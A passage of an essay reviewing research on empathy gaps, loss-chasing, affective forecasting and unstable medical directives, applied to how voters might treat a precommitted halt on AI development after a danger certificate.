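Without the instruction about feelings, losers bet roughly a fifth to a third more than they had planned, while winners kept close to their plans. In the first experiment, 34 of the 35 losers who changed their second bet raised it. The students knew the odds when they planned and had no time to forget their plans. They also hardly changed their first bets, so they were not simply enjoying the chance to change their minds.

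Andrade and Iyer attribute the higher bets to a hot-cold empathy gap. They argue that losers want a win to make them feel better, and that people planning calmly underestimate how strong that desire will be. To test this, they told half of the students in the second experiment, just before the second bet, not to let any feelings from the first gamble influence them. Losers who were told this exceeded their planned bets by 11 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for losers who weren't. This supports the explanation only weakly, because the instruction's effect on the pattern fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students may also have guessed what the researchers wanted, although the instruction didn't mention higher or lower bets.

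Students who raised their bets tended to report more anxiety during the second gamble than those who lowered them, so discovering that gambling was fun doesn't seem to explain the losers' choices.

### How a plan to stop fails

The same thing happens outside the laboratory. In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*, Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) compared people's plans with their behaviour in experiments and in the records of an online brokerage. Their 2023 working paper covers 187,521 traders, whose transactions were mostly bets on exchange rates. The brokerage required them to set a loss limit and a gain limit for every position, and it closed the position automatically if the price reached either one. Traders could move either limit before then.

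The brokerage therefore had a record of what each trader intended. About 46% of traders usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, planning to get out after a small loss but hold on for a larger gain. Another 32% usually did the reverse, and the rest set the two limits at equal distances.

When a position lost money, traders most often moved the loss limit further away. When it made money, they most often sold before it reached the gain limit. Allowing for borrowed money, the median position opened with a gain limit about 3.9 percentage points larger than its loss limit. By the time it closed, the loss limit was about 5.5 points larger than the gain limit. Some traders may have been responding to news, but half of all positions were open for 3.6 hours or less, which left little time for news to arrive.

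In a laboratory experiment by Heimer and colleagues, participants knew the odds, so new information about the bet could not influence their choices. They were offered up to 26 rounds of an even bet, with 50 cents at stake in each. One group first had to set loss and gain limits that they couldn't change. Of those who then chose to gamble, 84% had set a smaller limit for losses than for gains, with averages of $4.20 and $7.99. Another group decided round by round, and its members were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first round than after winning it.

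Heimer and colleagues explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. According to the theory, people also give unlikely outcomes too much weight, and each further dollar won or lost matters less to them than the one before.

Suppose a gambler can bet $10 on each of two coin tosses. She plans to stop if she loses the first and to play again if she wins. This gives her a 1 in 4 chance of winning $20, a 1 in 4 chance of breaking even and a 1 in 2 chance of losing $10. A single toss would give her an even chance of winning or losing $10. She prefers the plan because it offers a larger prize without a larger possible loss, and because she gives too much weight to the small chance of winning it.

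Then she loses the first toss, and the $20 prize is out of reach. She can accept the $10 loss, or play on with equal chances of breaking even and ending up $20 down. Suppose, for illustration, that the badness of a loss grows with its square root. A sure loss of $10 then counts as about 3.2. Losing $20 counts as about 4.5, so a 50% chance of losing it counts as about 2.2. Playing on now looks better, so she abandons the plan. If she had won the first toss, the same arithmetic would have favoured keeping the $10 instead of playing on as planned.

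She could have done this calculation before the first toss, because she learns nothing about the coin by losing. To check that people are attracted by a plan's odds, the researchers offered 148 other people a choice between keeping their money and playing one of two one-off lotteries. One lottery's spread of outcomes resembled that of the typical plan, and the other's resembled that of people's actual behaviour. About three-quarters chose to gamble, and 77% of those picked the lottery that resembled the plan.

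Andrade and Iyer's explanation requires the gambler to be upset and prospect theory doesn't, but both could be right. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, report that people who feel good about their reference point, the point from which they measure gains and losses, are frequently loss averse. Those who feel bad about it are often "gain seeking", meaning possible gains attract them more than possible losses put them off. A gambler who hates being $10 down would then have reason to keep playing both because of the loss itself and because of how it feels.

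### Binding limits and limits people can override

Some people seem to know that they won't keep to a plan. In the main experiment by Heimer and colleagues, about 95% of people agreed to start gambling when their limits were binding, 13 percentage points more than among people who had to decide round by round. Apparently, binding limits made people who didn't trust themselves to stop more willing to start, because they could rely on the limits.

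In another experiment, with 149 people, some participants learned before starting that they would be able to override their limits. They were about as willing to start gambling as participants with binding limits, but 80.7% of those who later reached a limit kept gambling. Heimer and colleagues call this an "illusion of commitment", in which people know they might be tempted to continue but overestimate how well a limit they can override will hold them back.

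The researchers also asked whether the plan or the later behaviour was the mistake. Instead of asking 160 people after the first round whether they wanted another, they asked for the most each would be willing to win or lose in total. Whether they had just won or lost, people set far lower limits for losses than for gains, much as planners had. Heimer and colleagues therefore treat the plan as the better guide to people's interests. That is reasonable for a gambler who has got carried away, but asking about totals also encourages people to think as they did when planning, so it is not a neutral test.

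### Overestimating how much a loss will hurt

People overestimate how much a loss will hurt, which is surprising if they also underestimate how it will affect them. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*, Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) gave 51 students $5 each and tossed a coin to decide whether they would win another $5 or lose $3. The students expected the $3 loss to affect their mood more than the $5 win. Those who lost were happier than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later, while those who won felt about as happy as they had expected. Losers had mostly expected to think about their disappointment, but they more often thought about the $2 they still had. Only about a dozen losers answered the question about their thoughts.

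Kermer and colleagues measured feelings, while the betting experiments measured choices, so their findings are compatible. A gambler may expect a loss to feel terrible, find it merely unpleasant, and still raise her bet to get rid of that feeling. She would then have overestimated how bad the loss would feel but underestimated how much the feeling would affect her behaviour. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) similarly report that how happy people are after winning or losing is unrelated to how loss averse they are when they choose.

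In their third experiment, Andrade and Iyer asked students to predict how they would feel after losing the first gamble, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 100 (good), with 50 as neutral. On average, students predicted 39 but reported 31 when they lost, so losing felt worse than they had expected. Of the 19 losers who then bet more than planned, 13 had underestimated how bad they would feel. The paper does not report the matching figure for losers who kept to their plans, so it is unclear whether underestimating the feeling is linked to betting more than planned.

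The two experiments differed in ways that might explain their conflicting results. Students who lost the coin toss in Kermer and colleagues' experiment still left with $2 more than they had brought, which made the loss easy to accept. Andrade and Iyer's students were losing pay they had expected to take home, and they had another bet to come. Neither experiment tested whether these differences mattered.

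Evidence from investors is closer to the coin-toss result. In *Financial Loss Aversion Illusion*, investors gave losses about 2.2 times the weight of gains when rating expected returns, but only about 1.2 times when rating returns they had experienced. The second ratio was statistically indistinguishable from equal weight. Whether people generally overestimate bad feelings is disputed, but even a voter who overestimates how miserable the standstill rule's costs will make her could fail to foresee that she will support a risky way of recovering them.

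### When losses make people cautious

Losses can lead people to take more risk or less. Heimer and colleagues note that Thaler and Johnson (1990) found people taking more risk after a loss if the next gamble could bring them back to even, while Shiv and colleagues (2005) found them taking less. Imas (2016) proposed that the difference depends on whether the loss is final. A trader who still holds shares that have fallen has a paper loss, which could still disappear, and is inclined to take more risk. Once she sells, the loss is realised, and she becomes more careful because she has a new starting point. Imas's own experiments supported this.

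Fear could make people less willing to take risks without making them more averse to loss. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge report that people with generalised anxiety disorder are more averse to risk than others but not more averse to loss. However, a lasting disorder is a poor model for a public scare. In Muda and colleagues' lottery experiment, people took slightly more risk as the draw approached, even though they felt worse. Someone drafting an emergency rule would therefore be mistaken to assume that the public will want to avoid risk just after a loss or a fright.

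Imas's distinction suggests that a drafter should ask whether people will still hope to undo the loss. People may be ready for caution after an accident whose damage is already done. But when a company has spent heavily on a half-finished AI system, the people who spent the money don't yet see it as lost for good.

### Chasing losses during a standstill

If the certificate arrives when a developer is two-thirds of the way through an expensive training run, stopping would make a painful loss certain, while an exemption would give the company a chance to recover its money. Its managers would be in much the same situation as the trader whose loss limit is about to close a position, and they may have sincerely approved the rule a year earlier.

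Loss-chasing could shorten a halt or prolong it, depending on which loss voters are trying to recover. Those who want to recover the money spent on the AI system could push to end the halt early. But if the halt has been putting people out of work for 80 days and the evaluator still has no answer, some people will want to extend it so that those losses aren't wasted.

The experiment with limits that people could override applies most clearly to the standstill. The standstill binds developers, but the legislature can repeal it, so for voters it is the kind of limit that four in five gamblers exceeded. Voters might also tolerate riskier training in the meantime because they expect the standstill to protect them. Heimer and colleagues worry about a similar effect from a European rule that requires investment firms to notify clients whose portfolios have fallen by at least 10% since the start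 of the quarter. They suspect that people will choose riskier investments because they expect a warning, and that most will ignore it when it comes. They didn't test this prediction on the firms' clients.

Much of the rest applies poorly to a legislature. The students were risking a few dollars, alone and with known odds, and could try to win back a loss within a minute. Even the traders, who had more at stake, were making private decisions that many of them had made dozens of times. A legislature might face a certified danger once in a generation. It would debate before voting, people outside the chamber would bear most of the losses, and everyone would learn something from the certificate that they didn't know when the rule passed. Legislators could then sensibly change their minds in response to that evidence, whereas someone betting on a fair coin gets no new evidence about the odds.

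The average change in behavior can also be a poor guide to how a majority would vote. In Andrade and Iyer's study, students who lost raised their bets on average, but about 60% of all the students left their second bet as planned. Most voters would keep the rule if they behaved like those students, but a large majority would repeal it if they behaved like the gamblers who reached a limit they could override.

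## Predicted and actual feelings after bad events

To study how well people predict their feelings after a serious event, such as a break-up or an election defeat, researchers have to wait for it to happen or find people who have already been through it. In a typical study, participants predict how happy they will be at a certain time after an event. Once the event has happened, the same people or a comparable group rate how happy they are. If the predictions are more extreme than the reported feelings, the difference is called an impact bias.

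Asking the same people to predict their feelings before a bad event and report them afterwards gives the fairest comparison, but researchers lose touch with many of them in between. Comparing people who imagine the event with others who have experienced it is quicker, but the two groups may differ. For instance, students who would take a break-up very badly may try harder to stay with their partners, so the group that has had a break-up would include fewer of them.

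### Break-ups, tenure and a governor's race

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) used both designs. At the University of Texas, 194 students who had never had a break-up rated their happiness at an average of 5.27 on a scale from 1 to 7, and predicted an average of 3.89 two months after a break-up. The 36 students whose relationships had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42.

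Some of those 36 may have wanted the break-up, while the forecasters may have pictured a partner leaving them. Gilbert and colleagues therefore studied tenure, a permanent university post that almost every assistant professor wants. Assistant professors predicted that their happiness would average 3.42 over the first five years after being refused tenure. Former colleagues who had failed to get tenure within the past five years averaged 4.71, although only seven of them took part. The assistant professors' forecasts for years six to ten were about right. They also overestimated how happy getting tenure would make them in the short term, predicting 5.90, while those who had recently got it reported 5.24.

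In the third study, the researchers questioned the same people twice about an event they couldn't control. They interviewed 57 voters leaving a polling station in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, but reached only 25 of them by telephone a month after George W. Bush beat Ann Richards. At the polling station, Richards's supporters rated their happiness at 5.00 and expected it to drop to 4.07 if she lost. A month after she lost, they rated it at 5.33. The paper gives the number of Richards supporters among the 25 as 15 in one place and 10 in another.

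The stakes are much higher in medical events. People overestimated how strongly they would react to the result of an HIV test, according to Sieff, Dawes and Loewenstein (1999), cited in the Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2022). *Accuracy and Artifact* (2012), a meta-analysis by Levine, Lench and colleagues that pools the results of many studies, puts that overestimate at 0.58 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's ratings vary), close to the average of 0.55 across all its studies.

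Kidney patients overestimated how much a transplant would help them. According to the Happier Lives Institute's summary of Smith and colleagues (2008), patients expected their quality of life to rise by about 25 points out of 100 within a year, but it rose by 15. They also remembered their quality of life before the operation as worse than they had rated it at the time. Because this makes the improvement look bigger than it was, patients may never notice that their forecasts were wrong.

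### Focalism

One explanation for these errors is focalism, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define as overestimating how much we will think about an event and underestimating how much other things will influence our thoughts and feelings. A football fan who imagines her team winning pictures the game but not her deadline at work. In a study of college football fans that Levine and colleagues describe, those who overestimated how much they would think about the result also made larger errors in predicting their happiness. When the researchers had fans consider what else would be on their minds after the game, the errors shrank but didn't disappear.

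Focalism also affects judgments about other people's lives. Schkade and Kahneman (1998) found that people in California and the American Midwest were about equally satisfied with life, but both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied. Californians liked their weather more than Midwesterners liked theirs, but weather affected overall satisfaction less than either group expected.

A voter considering the standstill rule is likely to make the same mistake. She can imagine how frightened she would be to read that the evaluator has certified a dangerous AI system. She is less likely to imagine an ordinary day three weeks later, when she also has to go to the dentist and find her son's shoes.

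### Immune neglect

Gilbert and colleagues proposed another cause, which they called immune neglect. People make themselves feel better about bad news in many ways, such as finding excuses, blaming the judges or deciding that they never wanted the prize. These methods work best when people don't notice using them, so people leave them out of their forecasts. Richards's supporters seem to have coped in this way. Before the election, they rated how good a governor Bush would be at 2.93 out of 7 and expected to give him the same rating if he won. A month after his victory they rated him 3.60, although he hadn't yet taken office.

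To test the idea more directly, the researchers gave participants bad news that was either easy or hard to explain away. In one experiment, students learned that either a computer program or a team of skilled clinicians had judged them to have the least attractive of three personality types. A computer's opinion is easier to dismiss. In this and two other experiments, forecasters expected distress to last equally long whether the news was easy or hard to explain away.

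If people fail to foresee how they will cope (immune neglect), they should overestimate their distress after bad events but not their joy after good ones. In the studies of break-ups, tenure and the election, the error was much larger for bad outcomes. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledged that the bad events might have been more powerful than the good ones. Immune neglect also can't explain why kidney patients expected too much of a transplant, though focalism can.

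People may adapt better to a setback they can't undo. The Happier Lives Institute describes a 2009 study of patients who'd had an ostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Patients with a reversible ostomy were less satisfied with life than those with a permanent one, perhaps because they were still waiting to return to their old lives. An engineer laid off during a 90-day halt might likewise find it harder to settle into another job than an engineer whose industry has closed for good.

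It's less clear how far immune neglect applies to fear of a persistent danger. A student who decides that her former boyfriend was dull loses nothing by it, even if she is wrong. Citizens who decide that the evaluator is incompetent will also feel better, but the AI system will be as dangerous as before. They could dismiss the evaluator more easily if they already distrusted it, so a finding from a contested evaluator might leave the public calmer than the same finding from a respected one.

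### Does the question create the bias?

Most of these studies asked people how happy they would be "in general" after an event, and later how happy they were in general, without mentioning the event. Levine and colleagues argued that participants understand the two questions differently. A student who has just imagined getting a bad exam grade may take the first question to mean "How happy will you feel about your grade?" When she answers the second, she may be thinking about something other than the grade.

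Their study of a psychology midterm makes it possible to test this. Students predicted their happiness, on a scale from 1 to 9, for the week after they learned their grade. Most of them then did worse than they had expected. These were the averages for those who did:

| Question | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Happy in general, asked in the usual way | 4.42 | 6.36 |
| Happy in general, asked after two clarifying questions | 5.40 | 6.03 |
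| Happy about the grade | 4.34 | 4.04 |

In the first row, students overestimated their unhappiness by 1.94 points. In the last row, the error was small enough to be due to chance. The predictions in these two rows are almost the same, as we would expect if students read both questions as being about the grade. About 60% of another group, when asked, said they had understood the general question to be about their feelings when thinking of the grade.

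Gilbert and colleagues had anticipated this objection in 1998. They argued that forecasters who don't realise they will have stopped thinking about an event are making a real mistake, which is an example of focalism. Levine and colleagues replied that focalism means giving the wrong answer to a question one has understood, whereas these students had misunderstood the question.

The middle row helps separate the two. Before the general question, these students were asked how happy they would feel about their grade, and then whether it would affect their overall mood. They were therefore less likely to mistake the general question for another one about the grade. The error fell to 0.63, about a third of its original size.

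Levine and colleagues therefore conclude that clarifying the question removed two-thirds of the bias. But part of the improvement came from the second group reporting less happiness after the exam than the first, probably by chance. The predictions moved by 0.98, half of the original error. On these figures, misunderstanding accounts for between half and two-thirds of the bias, and the rest is a real overestimate.

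Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013). One of their objections was that the clarifying questions might have reduced focalism itself by reminding students that other things would affect their mood. Levine, Lench and colleagues reported in their rejoinder, *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013), that students who had answered the extra questions still expected to think about their grade as much as the others did. That counts against the objection, but a student can expect to think about her grade just as much and still realise that other things will also affect her mood.

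The two teams also disagreed about the meta-analysis, which covered 84 studies. The overestimate averaged 0.80 standard deviations when researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay, 0.37 when they asked about the event after a delay, and about zero when they asked about the event straight away. Wilson and Gilbert complained of missing studies, miscoded results and a faulty classification, and their recalculation raised the last two figures to about 0.5. Each of these two figures rests on only seven studies, so neither team's estimate is very secure. The error was still larger for general questions after a delay, according to Levine and colleagues, even with Wilson and Gilbert's changes.

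Part of the disagreement was over whether two minutes count as a delay. In a new experiment, Levine and colleagues gave people a summary of a news story in which a child had died and asked them to predict how bad the full version would make them feel. The average prediction was 4.92 out of 9. People who read the full version and answered at once averaged 4.33, while those who watched a neutral two-minute video before answering averaged only 2.93. The researchers treat the forecasts as roughly accurate for the first moments because the gap between 4.92 and 4.33 wasn't statistically significant, but a true overestimate of that size is still possible.

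The dispute is therefore mainly about how well people predict how they will feel when they are thinking about the event. Both teams accept that people overestimate how much the event will affect their feelings at other times.

### Elections, disasters and epidemics

Public events produce the same pattern. Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked students how they would feel in the days after the election if Barack Obama won. John McCain's supporters predicted that their happiness would be about 3 out of 9, whether they were asked about their feelings in general or about the result. After the election, those who rated their happiness in general were 1.44 standard deviations happier than they had predicted. Those who rated their happiness about the result were as unhappy as they had predicted.

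Among supporters of both candidates, predictions also matched differences in happiness between people much better when the later question mentioned the election. The correlation between predicted and reported happiness was 0.89 for that question and 0.30 for the general one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions lined up perfectly with the reports. The 0.89 is high partly because Obama's supporters were pleased and McCain's weren't.

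The errors look large for mass-casualty disasters. The meta-analysis gives overestimates of 1.37, 0.60 and 1.16 standard deviations for the three studies by Dunn and Ashton-James (2008). But it classifies all three as asking about feelings in general after a delay, the method most likely to produce a large error. Some of the apparent overestimate may therefore come from the question, as it did with the exam grades.

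The attacks of 11 September 2001 show how far people's everyday mood can differ from their feelings about a bad event. In a study by Whalen and colleagues (2004), participants recorded their feelings in electronic diaries over several days, a few months before the attacks and again a few months after. Their everyday mood was no different the second time, but when the researchers asked how they felt about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. Either measure alone could have misled an observer, the diaries by suggesting that participants had got over the attacks and the answers by suggesting that they lived in constant dread.

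An epidemic is harder to study in this way because it doesn't happen on a single day. Levine and colleagues point out in their rejoinder that a question about a long event makes people summarise many different moments, some emotional and some not. Someone asked how she felt "about COVID-19" might have thought of the first lockdown, a relative in hospital or a dull week working at home. A 90-day standstill would pose the same problem, since the tenth week could feel very different from the day of the certificate.

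Happiness is also a poor stand-in for fear or anger, which are likely to matter more in an emergency. Aitken and colleagues (2021) found that runners overestimated how nervous and frustrated they would feel during a race, but showed no clear error in predicting how pleasant it would be overall. Someone could therefore correctly predict how unhappy a public threat would make her but misjudge how frightened she would be.

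### Expecting too much distress and too little change

The impact bias and the empathy gap are compatible, although they seem to contradict each other. The impact bias is mostly about how long a feeling will last and how much of life it will fill, while the empathy gap is about how much the feeling changes people's choices while they have it. People can therefore exaggerate their future distress and still underestimate what it will make them do. The students who imagined dancing in front of a class made the second error when they underestimated how strongly they would want to refuse.

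Take the invented voter who would bear a cost of $20 a month for a standstill when calm and $100 when alarmed, and who predicts in advance that she would bear $68. Suppose she expects to be alarmed for all 90 days of the halt but is alarmed only for the first 10. During those 10 days, her prediction is $32 too low. Over the whole halt, the cost she is willing to bear averages

(10 × $100 + 80 × $20) / 90 = about $29 a month,

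so the same prediction is also $39 too high. Real alarm would fade gradually and might flare up again, but a forecast could still be wrong in both directions.

Levine and colleagues argue that the intensity of a feeling often matters more to a decision than its duration, and that this can be sensible. Years after a child's death, parents may feel extreme distress only when they think about it, and in general feel much as they did before. They would still be right to keep their other children out of traffic. Similarly, evidence that the public would soon recover its spirits after an AI disaster is not an argument against preventing one. But a drafter choosing between a 30-day and a 90-day halt also has to know how long people will go on caring, and people predict the duration of their feelings less accurately than the intensity.

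An advance choice can go wrong because people dread a feeling that will fade. An engineer might vote against the standstill because she imagines being miserable for three months without work, when she would probably be miserable for two weeks and bored for the rest. Someone else might vote for a permanent ban because he expects to be afraid every day for as long as large AI systems exist, when the fear would occupy only part of his time.

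An advance choice can also leave out something that people will demand as soon as they are frightened. The standstill rule stops developers from training larger systems, but it doesn't apply to the one that the evaluator has just certified as dangerous. That might look like a reasonable compromise in a quiet year. When the certificate is issued, many voters may want the system switched off the same day, but the rule gives officials no power to do it.

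The timing of the legislature's meeting partly determines which error does more damage. In an emergency session during the first week, members will hear from people whose fear is at its peak and who may want far more than the rule provides. If the legislature has to vote on day 80 on whether to extend the halt, most of those people will have gone back to worrying about other things. A hearing or a newspaper interview about the danger could briefly revive their fear, much as a question about the attacks did for the people who kept diaries.

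## Medical directives compared with what patients later want

A patient who writes down her wishes for a future illness faces much the same problem as voters deciding on the standstill rule. Since at least the 1980s, researchers have compared such wishes with what patients later want.

The best-known document of this kind is the living will, in which a person states which treatments they would accept or refuse if they could no longer say so. According to the National Academies' *Clinician-Patient Communication and Advance Care Planning*, Americans saw it as a remedy for their fears that machines would keep them alive too long and that doctors would withdraw life support too soon. Living wills have done disappointingly little to make the care of dying people match what they want.

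In a psychiatric advance directive, someone who is well sets out what care they would want during a later episode of mental illness in which they lose decision-making capacity, the ability to understand and weigh a choice about treatment. They can ask for treatments as well as refuse them.

A self-binding directive goes further by telling clinicians to treat the person during a severe episode even if they refuse at the time. A woman with bipolar disorder, for example, has episodes of depression and of mania, when she can become elated, sleepless and reckless. While she is well, she could instruct her doctors to admit her to hospital once she has stopped sleeping and started giving away her savings, even if she insists that she has never felt better.

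A living will usually takes effect when the patient can't express any wish, but a self-binding directive takes effect while the patient is objecting to it. The standstill rule is closer to the self-binding directive because it is meant to hold even if voters come to hate it.

### Childbirth and hospital stays

Labour suits this research because its timing is roughly predictable, so researchers can question women before, during and after it. Christensen-Szalanski (1984), in *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values*, asked the same women about anaesthesia at several points. About a month before the birth and in early labour, they tended to want to avoid anaesthesia. Once labour was fully under way, they wanted to avoid the pain. A month after the birth, they were again inclined to do without anaesthesia.

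The women's preferences clearly changed, but they may have seen the change coming. A woman who wants to give birth without anaesthesia might expect to be tempted and hope to hold out, much as Read and van Leeuwen's hungry participants planned to eat more fruit than they ate. The paper's title suggests another explanation, that people give less weight to consequences further in the future. A woman could discount distant pain this way even if she knew exactly how bad it would be.

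The return to the original preference is harder to explain as learning. If labour had taught the women how much it hurts, they should have still wanted anaesthesia afterwards. Either they wanted it only while they were in pain, or they had begun to forget the pain, as Loewenstein's sixth proposition would predict. We can't tell from their answers whether a woman is a better judge during labour or a month later.

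In *Prospective longitudinal cohort questionnaire assessment of labouring women's preference*, Carvalho, Hilton and colleagues (2014) asked 40 women who were about to have labour induced whether they would rather have milder pain for longer or stronger pain for a shorter time, with the same amount of pain overall. The women preferred the milder, longer pain, and they preferred it more strongly when asked again within 24 hours of giving birth. However, they were choosing between two kinds of pain, not between pain and anaesthesia.

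Illness can also change people's wishes temporarily. Ditto and colleagues (2006) interviewed 401 people over the age of 65 three times, a year apart. Each time, they asked whether people would want four life-sustaining treatments in each of four imagined serious illnesses. They also interviewed 88 participants who had spent more than 48 hours in hospital during the study, on average 14 days after they went home.

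These 88 people wanted life-sustaining treatment less after their hospital stay than before it. By the next annual interview, several months later, their wishes had almost returned to where they started. The dip was larger for artificial feeding and CPR than for less invasive treatments.

If some of these people had signed a living will two weeks after going home, they might have refused treatment that they had wanted before and would want again by the following year. That would be a hot-to-cold gap if weakness and bad memories of the ward count as a hot state.

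The patients judged imagined illnesses at every interview, including the one just after they left hospital. The experiment therefore shows how a recent illness affects people's views about a hypothetical one. Those views may differ from what they would want if their own heart were failing. The average dip also doesn't show how many of the 88 patients changed their minds.

### What cancer patients will accept

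*Attitudes to chemotherapy* (Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues, 1990) found that cancer patients were much more willing than doctors, nurses or people without cancer to accept harsh treatment for a small chance of benefit. The researchers used a questionnaire to ask what benefit would make chemotherapy worth its side effects. Of 106 patients with newly diagnosed tumours at a London teaching hospital, 100 completed it, as did 100 matched people without cancer, 315 cancer doctors, and groups of general practitioners and cancer nurses.

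This study compares healthy people with a separate group of people who were already ill, so it can't establish that healthy people fail to foresee how much they will want to live. The hospital's patients had been referred there to consider chemotherapy, so people who didn't want it at all may have been missing from the group. Half of the patients answered the questionnaire again three months after starting treatment, but both sets of answers came after the diagnosis, so we can't tell from them what the patients would have said before it.

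Simple ignorance of chemotherapy is a less convincing explanation because the doctors and nurses, who saw its effects at work, were also less willing than the patients to accept it for a small benefit. Unlike the patients, most of them did not have cancer. An official who has studied AI accidents for years could likewise misjudge what she would accept once one threatened her family.

The cancer patients wanted more treatment than healthy people did, while Ditto and colleagues' patients wanted less treatment after a hospital stay than before it. Illness therefore doesn't always change treatment preferences in the same direction, and a directive drafted on the assumption that it does would be wrong for one of these groups.

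### How many people change their minds

In most studies, most people's end-of-life wishes stay the same. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) found that more than 70% of patients' preferences were stable in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), a review of 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients, reports less reassuring results. In 10 of these studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once.

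Part of the disagreement comes from how often researchers interviewed patients. Murali and colleagues argue that earlier reviews relied on studies with only two interviews a short time apart. Among the 15 newer studies they rated as good, each additional interview was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of patients who changed their preferences. They call this result exploratory because it rests on so few studies.

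The more often researchers interview patients, the more patients will give inconsistent answers, even if nobody changes their mind for good. Suppose a patient gives her usual answer 90% of the time and the opposite answer 10% of the time, at random. If researchers ask her twice, there is an 18% chance that her answers will differ. If they ask her seven times, the largest number of interviews in the review, there is a 52% chance that at least one answer will differ from the others. Some of the patients whom Murali and colleagues counted as changing may have been undecided.

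When a study gave several estimates of how many patients changed their preferences, the reviewers used the highest, which could have raised the review's figures. A few studies also counted patients who dropped out as having stable preferences, which could have lowered them. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* notes that most research on older people's changing preferences covers white people living at home in North America or Europe, so the rates may not hold for other groups.

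Some care preferences are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed 82 frail older people for 24 weeks, with 64 remaining at the end. At least 80% gave the same answer each time about the importance of being comfortable, remaining independent, supporting those close to them, staying out of hospital and having a better quality of life. Only 61% did so about the importance of extending life.

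The overall share who thought extending life was important changed much less, from 43% at the start to 32% after 12 weeks and 39% after 24. Many of the individual changes must have cancelled each other out. Support for the standstill rule could likewise look steady in monthly polls while a large minority of voters switched sides.

Murali and colleagues found that patients changed their broad goals about as often as their preferences for particular treatments. This suggests that a law would not necessarily stay closer to what people want if it stated only what they wanted to protect and left the details until later.

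Patients without a clear preference at the start were the most likely to change where they wanted to die, and those who wanted to die at home were the least likely. Hopelessness, depression and psychological distress were also linked to changes in preference, each in only one study. One study found that patients who felt hopeless became more interested in quality of life than in living longer. Another found that distressed patients changed their preferred place of death, some to home and some to an institution. No study that examined age or gender found that either made a difference.

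Making a formal plan doesn't seem to keep patients from changing their minds later. I.M. Matters (2012), an American College of Physicians publication, describes a two-year study in which nearly half of the patients were inconsistent about life-sustaining treatment. Change was more common among those whose health got worse, but some people in stable health also changed their minds, and having an advance directive made no difference. Auriemma and colleagues had linked advance planning to more stable preferences, but in the trials that Murali and colleagues reviewed, planning between interviews had no significant effect.

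### What people with bipolar disorder think of binding themselves

People with bipolar disorder have often already been in the hot state and recovered from it. For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) asked 932 people who reported a clinical diagnosis whether others should respect an advance plan "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of these, 719 (77%) thought this was definitely or probably a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) thought it was a bad one.

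The researchers then analysed written reasons from 565 of them. Among the 463 who supported self-binding directives, 411 (89%) said that illness distorted their thinking. Far fewer mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment in time (13%) or others such as having more control over their own lives (8%). One supporter said that permitting staff to detain her if necessary gave the power back to her.

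About half of the 65 opponents worried about practicalities, especially that a plan could become out of date. Forty per cent thought that their judgment could still be valid when they were ill, and the same share objected that overruling people would harm their rights or dignity. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another described mania as a happy and productive state in which life moved forward, considered depression far more destructive, and feared that a psychiatrist would press for treatment of the mania anyway.

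A few opponents had the opposite worry, that a directive would interfere with good treatment. They trusted a doctor's assessment at the time more than a guess written the year before.

The survey's figures probably overstate support among people with bipolar disorder. The charity Bipolar UK sent the questionnaire to 20,134 people, and about 6% of them completed it or a parallel version for carers. The question began by saying that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. It is also easier to call such a statement a good idea than to sign one. According to *Why have I not been told about this?*, an earlier report on the same survey, 88% wanted to plan their care in advance but 64% had not done so.

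In the earlier report, people who had been through compulsory treatment were more interested in binding themselves, as were those who trusted mental health services. Of those who gave written reasons, 36% of supporters and 25% of opponents had been detained at least once. There were only 65 opponents, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the figures suggest that experiencing coercion doesn't usually turn people against it.

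Gergel and colleagues also cite a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of people who were treated involuntarily later thought the treatment was justified. But this is their view after recovering, so it can't settle the matter for those who think their wishes during the episode should have counted too.

Mental health laws in parts of Europe, North America and Australasia provide for self-binding directives. Elsewhere, the main obstacle has been the fear that clinicians will act on a directive before the person has lost decision-making capacity. Only 12 of the 565 people raised this concern. Most seemed to think the change in their thinking during a severe episode would be obvious. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports advance planning, but it rejects the idea of impaired decision-making capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment.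 Self-binding directives rely on both, so it is hard to see how the committee could accept them.

### How far experience helps

Someone who has had several manic episodes can base her directive on what happened last time. She may not be able to recall how mania felt, but she can find out what she did. Her bank statements show what she spent, and her sister remembers her refusing medication and can say how long it took before she was glad of treatment. If a directive works badly, she can revise it before the next episode. Her forecast therefore depends less on imagining a different state of mind, which is where empathy gaps arise.

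People writing a living will have no experience of dying, and many have never been seriously ill. Voters considering the standstill rule similarly have no earlier certificate to look back on. A history of false alarms wouldn't help them much unless people had believed them at the time.

Experience doesn't reliably correct the empathy gap. Van Boven and colleagues point out that it persists even for situations as ordinary as asking for help. They also describe an experiment in which agents tried to buy objects from their owners over four rounds. The agents gradually raised their offers as they learned what owners would accept. But they learned nothing general about the effect of ownership, and when the experimenters introduced a different object of similar value, they again started with offers that were far too low.

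A woman with bipolar disorder might write a good directive about mania but a poor one about depression. Similarly, people who have lived through a pandemic might know how the public reacts to lockdowns but misjudge how it would react to a halt in AI development.

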